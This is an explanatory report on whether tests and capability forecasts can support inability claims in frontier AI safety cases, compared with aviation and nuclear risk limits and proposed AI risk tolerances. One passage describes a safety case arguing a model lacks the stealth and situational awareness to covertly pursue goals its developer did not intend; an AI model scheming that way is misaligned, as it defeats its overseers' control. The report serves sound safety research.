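# Whether forecasts of AI capability emergence can meet quantified risk tolerances

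## What does it mean to claim that an AI model will still fail at a dangerous task?

Before release, AI developers test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model fails these tests, its developer can argue that it is safe to release in that respect, because nobody can use a model to do something it cannot do. This argument depends on an *inability claim*, the claim that an AI model cannot perform a specified dangerous task, now or within a stated period.

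Inability claims usually appear inside a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The format comes from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes that leading AI developers' safety policies and international research agendas increasingly include it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template for cyberattacks and chose inability because they considered it the simplest argument. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm, or that a capable model would reliably behave well. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses inability to mean that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

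Google DeepMind has published a case of this kind for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the argument. According to the case, the model could cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend only if it had both top human-level stealth and enough awareness of its own situation, and tests on stand-in tasks indicate that it lacks at least one of these.

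A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. A *risk tolerance*, also called a risk threshold, is a stated limit on the acceptable likelihood of harm of a given severity. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule limiting how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled but capability thresholds easier to evaluate, and recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. If a capability threshold is set this way, a developer who shows that a model falls below it is also indirectly making a claim about the probability of harm.

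Suppose a model makes forty attempts at a set of hard cyber tasks and solves none. Such results were ordinary until recently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. What can a developer conclude from forty failures?

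### Three claims from one score

The developer can say that this model failed these tests if it has an accurate record and has checked that the tests ran properly. But forty failures in forty runs do not show that the success rate is zero. If every run has the same chance of success *p*, independently of the others, the probability of forty straight failures is (1 − *p*)^40, which drops to 2.5% when *p* is about 8.8%. The record therefore rules out, at 97.5% confidence, a success rate above about 8.8%. It does not rule out 5%, and a tool that works one time in twenty may still be useful to an attacker.

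The developer must show much more to claim that this model cannot do the real task. Goemans and colleagues call the move from test results to this claim a substitution, because a claim about a test suite stands in for a claim about the world. The substitution holds only if the tasks resemble what a real attacker would need to do, the pass mark corresponds to real usefulness, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Checking the pass mark requires knowing how people of different skill levels score on the same tasks without the model.

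*Elicitation* is the effort put into prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out that ability, and it can change whether a model succeeds. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, plotted success against budget for ten models on 71 such tasks, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token cap. A model that never succeeds with 2 million tokens may therefore succeed with more. Goemans and colleagues add that a well-resourced state may hold private data on software vulnerabilities and could use it to train the model further than any evaluator can.

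Such a claim also depends on how many attempts the model gets and whether it loses its progress when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published record in which models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones on the way to a dangerous goal. The paper calculates how many attempts, each a try at one milestone, a model could make while its chance of reaching the goal stays at or below 1 in 100, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if each failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps the milestones it has already passed. Both figures assume that the model's chances in real use are no better than its chances from the starting points that the testers prepared, and the tests do not check that.

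The most ambitious claim is that the *next* model will still be unable to do the task. This claim needs a *capability forecast*, a prediction of what a later model will score or when a model will first succeed at a task, because tests of today's model can't establish what a model that may not exist yet will be unable to do. Many forecasts extrapolate the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter 80%. It estimates a time horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which means that AISI would expect the model to succeed four times in five on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite and the budget stays at 2.5 million tokens.

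A careful developer would keep a *safety margin*, the distance between the forecast or measured capability and the level thought dangerous. Its size should depend partly on the likelihood of a *trend break*, a jump in capability that the extrapolation method does not allow for. Such a jump can occur even in AI models that have already been released. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that someone outside the laboratory finds a better elicitation technique, which would suddenly give users of those models abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

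Predicting when models will first succeed at a task is harder than extrapolating scores that are already improving. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), researchers tried to use weaker models to predict when a stronger one would begin to succeed at a benchmark. This worked on two benchmarks with models trained using roughly a quarter of the computation needed for success, but on two others it worked only with models trained using about half. These were ordinary language and mathematics tests, now old, but how far ahead the researchers could predict clearly depended on the task.

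### What a zero hides

A pass/fail score can stay at zero while the ability it measures improves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example from classification. A model's probability for the correct answer can rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question, and its accuracy will still be zero as long as one wrong answer to each question remains more probable.

Long tasks hide more. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, the model has the same chance at each, and one failed step ends the run. The chance of completing the attack is the step chance multiplied by itself 32 times:

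| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Chance that ten runs all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 99% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | under 0.1% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 80% to 90% halves its error rate, but ten runs of the full task would most likely all fail both before and after. Raising it from 90% to 98% takes the model from usually failing all ten runs to completing about half of them. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative, but in general, success on the full task stays near zero while per-step reliability improves, then rises quickly.

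AISI's test range "The Last Ones" is a real case with the same number of steps. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished, so it would score zero on a pass/fail basis. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 and also completed a second range that no model had completed before. A claim made in February that "the next model" would be unable to finish would have held for about two months, and "the next model" can include a later version of the one already being tested.

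Evaluators can reveal gradual improvement by scoring partial progress, or by enlarging the test set or sampling the model many more times so that a success rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes visible. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cautions that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after the jump, and that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters in practice. Finer scoring also does not remove every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition from different random starting points and replaced pass/fail scoring with a continuous error measure. The results still fell into separate clusters, which shows that some of the abruptness was in the models.

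### Intervals for a trend and for the next model

A single-number forecast is of little use to a safety case because it is almost always wrong by some amount. Forecasters therefore give ranges, and two kinds of range look alike on a chart.

In an invented example, an analyst plots the time horizons of ten models, released two months apart, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. Individual models typically fall half a doubling above or below the line. Extended to six months after the latest release, the line reaches 4 hours. A 95% *confidence interval* for the trend line reflects the uncertainty in estimating the line from ten points, and here it runs from about 2 to 8 hours. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. It also has to allow for the next model's scatter around the line, so at 95%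 it runs from about 1.4 to 11.6 hours. If the dangerous cyber tasks need a ten-hour horizon, only the prediction interval is wide enough to include it.

The formulas differ by a single term. With *n* models, a typical scatter *s* and a multiplier *t* taken from standard tables, the confidence interval extends on either side of the line by

$$t\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}}$$

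where $x_0$ is the forecast date, $\bar{x}$ the average release date and $S_{xx}$ the sum of squared distances of the release dates from that average. The prediction interval has an extra 1 under the square root. More data from a longer period shrinks the two fractions towards zero, and the 1 stays. Even an analyst who knew the line perfectly would be left with a range from about 2 to 8 hours for the next model.

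An inability claim concerns the next model, so the relevant interval is the prediction interval. A trend estimate can be stable and still predict the next model poorly. AISI found that leaving out any single model kept its estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the next two models it reported on were well above the trend. AISI had said that its fitted curve was not a prediction. Published charts often include another kind of band, which shows the uncertainty in each existing model's measured horizon.

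Comparing a forecaster's prediction intervals with outcomes shows whether the stated confidence level is accurate. *Coverage* is the share of prediction intervals that contain the observed value. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain the observed value 70% of the time, their coverage is 70% and the stated 95% is too high.

If a forecaster's 95% intervals have 95% coverage, 5% of outcomes fall outside them. Only outcomes above the interval matter for safety, since a model weaker than forecast does no extra harm. If the misses are split equally between the two sides, 2.5% of outcomes lie above the interval, and a developer who places the capability threshold exactly at its upper end accepts a 1 in 40 chance that the next model crosses the threshold. Coverage alone does not determine how the misses are split, and if they were all on the high side, the chance would be 1 in 20.

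### The probability in a claim and the confidence behind it

Suppose a safety case claims that "the probability of serious harm from this model is at most 1 in 10,000 a year". The 1 in 10,000 figure is part of the claim. The confidence anyone should have that the claim is true is separate and may have its own figure, such as 95%.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish confidence in a claim from any probability the claim states, using the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If one in twenty such forecasts has turned out wrong, the forecast deserves 95% confidence. That figure describes the forecasting process and the reasons behind the forecast, and the forecast may itself state a probability. They point out that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. A very strong claim ("this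 system poses no cyber risk") tends to earn low confidence, and a weaker, quantified claim may earn more.

The developer's confidence in a claim often affects the overall risk more than the number in the claim does. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in the limit of 1 in 10,000, and that if the reasoning is mistaken, the true probability is 1 in 100 a year. The overall probability of harm is then up to 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000, which is about six times the stated limit. Tightening the claim to 1 in a million would barely help, because the 5% chance that the reasoning is mistaken would still contribute 5 in 10,000.

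If the next model has a 1 in 40 chance of crossing a capability threshold, the chance of disaster is lower, because somebody would still have to misuse the model and defences would have to fail. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power set limits far below 1 in 40. A developer who counts on misuse being unlikely or defences holding to meet such a limit is no longer relying on the model's inability alone. Can test scores and capability forecasts, with errors of the size described here, support a limit on harm of 1 in 10,000 a year or stricter?

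## What probability targets do safety-critical industries use, and how do they show they meet them?

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power publish probability limits of 1 in 10,000 a year or stricter, and manufacturers and operators must argue that they meet them. Nobody could confirm by testing that a system meets the strictest limits, so engineers rely on calculations from the failure rates of parts, on design rules, and, for software, on evidence of how carefully it was written.

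### The main targets

The best-known target comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. For failure conditions that might kill or seriously injure a few people, the figure is one in ten million per flight hour.

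The one-in-a-billion target dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should together cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion flight hours. The FAA has kept this figure because aircraft certified under it and the accompanying design rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

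The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels for the risk that accidents at a nuclear site pose to any one person outside it. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), a new site should keep that person's risk of death below 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, inspectors need not press for further improvements. Neither number is a legal limit, and the law requires operators to reduce risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable, even if they meet the 1 in 10,000 level. In a 2026 consultation draft of the same document, ONR keeps both numbers but tells inspectors not to treat 1 in a million as a target.

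The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has goals for limiting damage to the reactor core, whether or not anyone is hurt. It uses these as stand-ins for its 1986 safety goals, under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks of accidental death and cancer death that people nearby already face.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. The level limits the chance that a system that acts rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, fails when needed. For a system that works continuously, the level limits dangerous failures per hour.

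| Source | Limit or goal | Counted per | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 1 in 1 billion | flight hour | One catastrophic failure condition |
| ONR, basic safety level | 1 in 10,000 | year | Death of a given person off the site |
| ONR, basic safety objective | 1 in 1 million | year | Death of a given person off the site |
| ONR, the same two levels for large accidents | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million | year | Accidents at the site killing 100 or more |
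| NRC | 1 in 10,000 | reactor-year | Core damage |
| NRC | 1 in 100,000 | reactor-year | Large release before people nearby can evacuate |
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | demand | Safety function fails when needed |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | demand | Safety function fails when needed |
| IEC 61508, level 4, continuous use | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | hour | Dangerous failure |

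### Why the numbers cannot be ranked

A limit of one in a billion per flight hour is not 100,000 times stricter than a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, because an hour is much shorter than a year and an airline fleet flies many hours. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure condition exactly at the hourly limit would occur about once in 330 years. With a hundred such conditions, one would occur about every three years. The FAA does not regard its figures as accident-rate goals, and a fleet that performed this badly would soon be grounded.

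Converting a probability of failure per demand into an accident rate requires knowing how often demands occur. A shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands allows, on average, one accident in 10,000 years if it is needed once a year, but one in about 27 years if it is needed daily. The two scales of IEC 61508, per demand and per hour, differ by a factor of 10,000. Since a year has 8,760 hours, they are consistent if there is roughly one demand a year.

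The targets also cover different events. ONR's figure of 1 in 10,000 is the risk to one person from all the facilities on a site combined. Koessler and colleagues quote it per plant-year, which would make it a figure for a single plant. An accident that killed hundreds of people might add little to any one person's risk, so ONR has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 or more. ONR also warns that annual averages are a poor guide when the risk is concentrated in a short period, and it does not accept a short duration as the only justification for a higher risk. Under the same approach, an AI developer whose model is dangerous for three months, until defences improve, could not simply average the risk over a year.

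The aviation figure also leaves out some causes of accidents. The FAA does not think it feasible to quantify flight crew errors, and it restricts its probabilities to hazards that are "statistically controllable". Manufacturers must consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage or other intentional acts. Many AI capability thresholds exist because of deliberate misuse, so using the one-in-a-billion figure for them would apply it to a kind of cause that the FAA excluded.

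### Building a small number from larger ones

Aircraft manufacturers start by listing what each system does and what would happen if it stopped doing it or did it wrongly. For every catastrophic failure condition, the FAA then wants them to show that no single failure, however improbable, can cause it, and that the combinations of failures that could cause it are rare enough.

To work out how rare they are, engineers draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. One combination in the FAA's own worked example has two parts. A component fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, so the chance that it fails during a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 in 100,000. A second component fails at 1 in a million per hour, but nobody notices until the next check, which may be 10 hours away. The chance that it has already failed is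 therefore up to 1 in 100,000. The chance of both on one flight is

$$2.5\times10^{-5}\times 10^{-5}=2.5\times10^{-10}$$

which is 1 in 10 billion per flight hour. The engineers add up all the combinations and compare the total with one in a billion.

They may multiply the two chances only if the failures are independent. If one in every hundred failures of the first component also disabled the second, perhaps because a fire reached both, both would fail at once at a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, a thousand times the calculated figure. Engineers therefore devote much of the design work to keeping failures independent. They give backup systems their own power and wiring and route them through different parts of the aircraft. The FAA also asks for studies of anything that could defeat this separation, from burst tyres and leaking fluids to a maintenance error repeated on both sides. If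 a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the whole set counts as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic.

The failure rates used in these calculations come from tests and service records, and the FAA acknowledges that they are not typically precise enough for accurate estimates. It can accept a result up to three times the nominal limit as being "on the order of" one in a billion, and it wants extra conservatism where nobody can validate a critical assumption. Even a manufacturer that calculates a probability of one in a billion has not complied if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

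Nuclear operators build similar models of whole plants, called probabilistic safety analyses. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a British version of the EPR reactor compares the results of one with the regulator's stricter objectives, as part of a wider argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. ONR tells its inspectors to treat the targets as approximate guidelines and to avoid arguments about refining the data to get just under a limit, since a small change to an estimate does not make an unsafe plant safe. ONR's 2026 draft says that major metal structures such as pressure vessels have failed so rarely that engineers often cannot calculate a plausible failure frequency for them. Operators instead argue that the metal is as free of defects as possible and would tolerate those that remain.

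The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a safety argument can go wrong. Its flight-control software could push the nose down in response to a single sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the malfunction and correct it in time. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress passed a certification law that instructed the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the FAA's current guidance follows that instruction.

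### How much testing would be enough?

The calculation for forty failed cyber runs applies equally to a safety system, with the system's failures taking the place of the model's successes. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the value that would give such a clean record a probability of exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

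When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The same formula works for continuous operation if *n* is the number of hours and the system is equally likely to fail in every hour. At 97.5% confidence, the 3 becomes 3.7.

To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 per demand, an engineer needs about 3,000 demands without a failure. A test rig that simulates one demand every ten minutes would finish in three weeks. Supporting a limit of one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce this to 340 years. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners would have to fly for a thousand years without the failure occurring, far longer than any airliner type stays in service. A single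 failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then corrected the fault, they would have a different system and, strictly speaking, would have to start again.

The fault tree makes the problem manageable because engineers need direct evidence only for the components. In the FAA's example, supporting the two component failure rates takes about 300,000 and 3 million hours without a failure, and the hypothetical fleet flies 3 million hours a year. Directly testing the combined failure rate of 1 in 10 billion per hour would take 30 billion hours. The engineers replace that impossible test with two feasible ones and an argument that the failures are independent, so the final figure depends on that argument being sound.

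Some targets can be checked against operating experience. Commercial reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the NRC's goal of one per 10,000. The record mixes designs of very different ages, and most of the reactors were never under the NRC's authority. It can provide evidence against a claim about reactors in general, but it is far too short to confirm the calculated figure for one new plant.

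### Why software is harder

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail by observing other valves of the same make. Software fails whenever conditions trigger a mistake that has been in it since installation, not because it wears out. Every copy has the same mistakes, so using a second copy as a backup gives no protection against them.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the statistical ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing the finished program is impractical, by the arithmetic above. Another method is to record how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix bugs, and to extrapolate. Butler and Finelli found that this would also take an impractical amount of testing at the required reliability.

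The remaining option was to have separate teams write different versions of the program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, several moderately reliable ones would together be very reliable. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 with 27 programs written separately to the same specification. In a million test cases, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To measure how often the versions of a life-critical program fail together, engineers would have to test the combination for as long as they would test a single ultra-reliable program. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish the level of reliability life-critical software needs.

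Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an assessor should believe after watching a program run for *t* hours without a failure. If the assessor began with no view about the failure rate, treating all values as equally plausible, the probability that the program survives another *x* hours is

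$$\frac{t}{t+x}$$

which equals one half when *x* = *t*. A thousand faultless hours thus give the program an even chance of another thousand. An assessor can come away from a test of feasible length believing in one failure per billion hours only by having been nearly convinced beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered where such a conviction might come from, including the quality of the development process, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. They thought all of these useful but found none strong enough to justify so small a number.

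A flight program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can demonstrate that before the program goes into service. Neither paper shows that flight software is unreliable.

Aviation relies on standards for how software is developed and checked rather than on longer tests. DO-178B, an industry standard for airborne software published in 1992, set no numerical requirements for software errors because its drafters judged that no available method deserved enough confidence. DO-178C, which replaced it in 2011, takes the same position. It sorts software into five levels according to the harm a malfunction could do. At the highest level, developers must meet 71 objectives. For example, they must trace the code back to written requirements and test it until they have shown that each condition in every decision can by itself change that decision's outcome. For many objectives,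 someone other than the author must do the checking.

The FAA accepts this kind of evidence for complex systems because it may be impossible to determine all the states a system could be in, or there may be too many to test. The highest level therefore certifies how much care the developers took, rather than a measured failure rate, and nobody has established how much each objective lowers that rate. The main support for the approach is the good service record of software developed this way. However, checking code against requirements does not reveal whether the requirements themselves are dangerous. The 737 MAX software, for example, broadly did what its designers had specified.

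In its 2026 draft, the British nuclear regulator ONR similarly looks for a good production process and an independent assessment of both the process and the finished system. If an operator cannot demonstrate that one safety system is reliable enough, it may use two systems of different design, each with a weaker target. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million demands if they were independent, and 3,000 simulated demands are enough to test each one. The operator has to justify assuming independence by showing that the two systems do not share design faults, for example because they use different technologies.

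### What a fair comparison with AI has to include

Aircraft manufacturers have never observed a rate of one in a billion, so the shortness of an AI developer's tests is not a good enough reason by itself to reject the inability claims based on them. But aircraft manufacturers also have other evidence, and most of it has no obvious counterpart in AI.

Safety engineers can estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing it into more common events whose rates they have measured. A developer could also divide a long cyberattack into steps, but multiplying a model's small chances of success at each step could understate its chance of completing the attack, because every step depends on the same model. If a new training method makes the model better at planning or at recovering from errors, its chances improve at many steps at once. Aircraft engineers would call this a common cause and would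 not multiply the probabilities until they had ruled it out.

Aircraft manufacturers also control their designs. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA expects it to at least assess whether the existing safety analysis still applies. AI developers have less control, because better elicitation can make a model more capable even after its release.

The most important difference for claims about future models is how closely a new system resembles earlier ones. The FAA may accept an earlier system's good service record as evidence for a new one if their designs and operating conditions are closely similar. A developer who says that the next model will still be unable to carry out an attack also relies on the record of earlier models. But the next model is being built to be more capable, so it will differ from earlier models in capability, which is what the developer's claim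 is about.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft manufacturers in that they can repeat many of their tests at low cost. For a short task, a developer may be able to afford 3,000 runs. If the model fails every run, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts under those conditions. As with the airline fleet, whether this is reassuring depends on exposure. If attackers made 10,000 attempts, a success rate just below the bound would give them nearly ten successes on average.

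## What risk tolerances have been proposed for frontier AI?

AI has no counterpart to the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from *frontier AI* (the most capable general-purpose models) would count as intolerable. Koessler and colleagues point out that the companies could base these thresholds on model capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Researchers and officials have since proposed several kinds of limit, and they disagree mainly about how much to rely on estimates of the probability of harm.

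### Should a limit on harm decide what a company may release?

Koessler and colleagues want each company to write down how much harm it would accept, and at what probability, before it estimates what its model might do. A company that makes the estimate first has a strong incentive to find the result acceptable. Companies can also state their limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as deaths or dollars. If they instead set a separate capability threshold for each danger, they may accept far more risk from one than from another without noticing. A regulator who limits harm can let companies find the best safeguards instead of prescribing ones that may soon be outdated.

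The main argument against relying on such limits, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Few incidents have occurred, so the estimates come mostly from models and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also divided between developers, who know what their systems can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about malicious groups and weak points in society. A binding limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company could partly address these problems by asking different experts to estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the agent, instead of asking each expert for the overall risk.

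A further objection is that a general-purpose model has more consequences than its developer can foresee, so regulators would need to specify which ones the limit should cover. Another is that someone would have to decide how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model.

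They conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto. A company could also keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too lax, if it had good reasons to distrust the estimates. This flexibility is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it weakens the limit because the company judging an estimate's reliability is often the one that wants to release the model.

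Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the limit a much larger role by setting a risk tolerance first and deriving the other thresholds from it. Ideally, they would express the tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they would limit the probability of a described event, such as a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The 10% only illustrates the format. If the risk stayed at that level for ten years, the chance of at least one such event would be about 65%.

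Multiplying probability by severity treats a 10% chance of losing $10 million as equal to a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion, because the expected loss is $1 million in both cases. Regulators who particularly want to avoid large accidents do not treat such risks as equal. Campos and colleagues also offer a template that avoids this problem by having a developer limit the yearly chance of a loss of a stated size.

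They then set two thresholds that developers can measure. One is for a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and the other is for how well the safeguards work. Once a developer has fixed the tolerance and one of these thresholds, the other follows. In simplified form,

$$R(c)\,(1-s)\le T$$

where $R(c)$ is the yearly probability of the harm if a model of capability $c$ had no safeguards, $s$ is the share of that risk that the safeguards remove, and $T$ is the tolerance.

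Suppose that the tolerance is 1% a year and that a model without safeguards would create a 20% risk. Safeguards then have to remove at least 95% of that risk. If the best available safeguards remove only 80%, the developer has to limit the model's capability so that $R(c)$ is at most 5%. Campos and colleagues think developers will often have to limit capability in this way, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks. A developer that cannot meet the safeguard threshold would have to pause development. A developer that relies only on the model's inability to cause harm in effect sets $s$ to zero, so $R(c)$ has to be below the tolerance.

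The hard part is estimating $R(c)$. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts repeatedly. A survey might ask which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The answers would link test scores to real-world risk, but only as accurately as the experts had judged it. If their estimate of the risk is five times too low, a developer can meet every threshold and still create five times the tolerated risk.

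Campos and colleagues also want developers to do most of this work before training ends, and to use *scaling laws* to predict which safeguards they will need. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used in training. The method therefore requires a capability forecast as well as a risk estimate.

Both groups think regulators should ultimately set the limits. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) agree in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of proposals from the University of California, Berkeley. They cite a survey of AI experts in which 51% to 78% wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

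### What should the limit count?

A risk tolerance must specify the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit companies' yearly planning, but building a biological weapon may take several years, so a tolerance covering only one year could miss harm that a model released today eventually causes. The tolerance must also specify which dangers it covers, and it should be stricter if it covers fewer. For example, US space launch regulators once limited the risk from each of three kinds of accident to 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total almost unchanged.

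A harder choice is whether to limit the total risk or only the risk a new model adds. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the added risk, and to state the limit in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because the same percentage rise costs many more lives when the cause of death is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. The size of the added risk depends on the starting point, which could be the world without AI, the world with the company's own earlier models, or the world with its competitors' models too.

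If every company compares its new model with the previous one, total risk can grow without anyone exceeding a limit. For example, if each release may add one percentage point to the yearly probability of some disaster, six releases in a year could raise it by six points even though each complied. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn of this effect and note that developers use several starting points for comparison. Raman and colleagues are especially worried about models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are free to download, because a developer cannot withdraw them if the risk proves too high. A fixed starting point, such as the world before language models, would prevent this build-up of risk, but it would become harder to estimate every year because nobody can observe what cybercrime would now be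 like without language models.

### How strict should it be?

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries have mostly copied each other's limits. Their limits for large accidents still differ widely. British regulators of dangerous goods in transit accept a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, while the Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because no other industry offers comparable benefits. Shipping regulators have done a similar analysis using company revenues to measure benefits, but revenues would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

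Raman and colleagues reject this kind of weighing for intolerable risks, which they believe no benefit could justify. They would weigh benefits against risks only at lower levels of danger.

Some researchers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, want a numerical limit on the probability that AI causes human extinction. Many regulators limit any one person's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability, so the same limit would allow a 1 in a million chance of extinction each year. Existing limits like this one do not settle what the number for AI should be.

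The British figure for large accidents, a 1 in a million chance per year of 1,000 deaths, works out to an average of 0.001 deaths a year. For an event that would kill 8 billion people, keeping the same average requires a probability of 1 in 8 trillion a year, which is 8 million times stricter than the limit based on individual risk. Neither calculation gives any weight to people who would otherwise have been born later. Anyone who proposes an extinction limit has to choose between such rules on ethical grounds, because the choice cannot be settled with evidence about AI.

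At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, AISI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, brought together AI experts and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. The participants debated whether AI should borrow limits from other industries at all. According to AISI and the OECD's account, some argued that frontier AI changes constantly, has little history of incidents, and serves so many purposes that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That reply addresses the objection about a short history but not the one about many purposes, because a reactor's designers can concentrate on how one kind of plant might release radiation.

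Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgments behind it. It can hide technical differences too. Campos and colleagues describe the FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but the limit applies separately to each of an assumed hundred failure conditions. Applying it to all catastrophic accidents combined would be a hundred times stricter.

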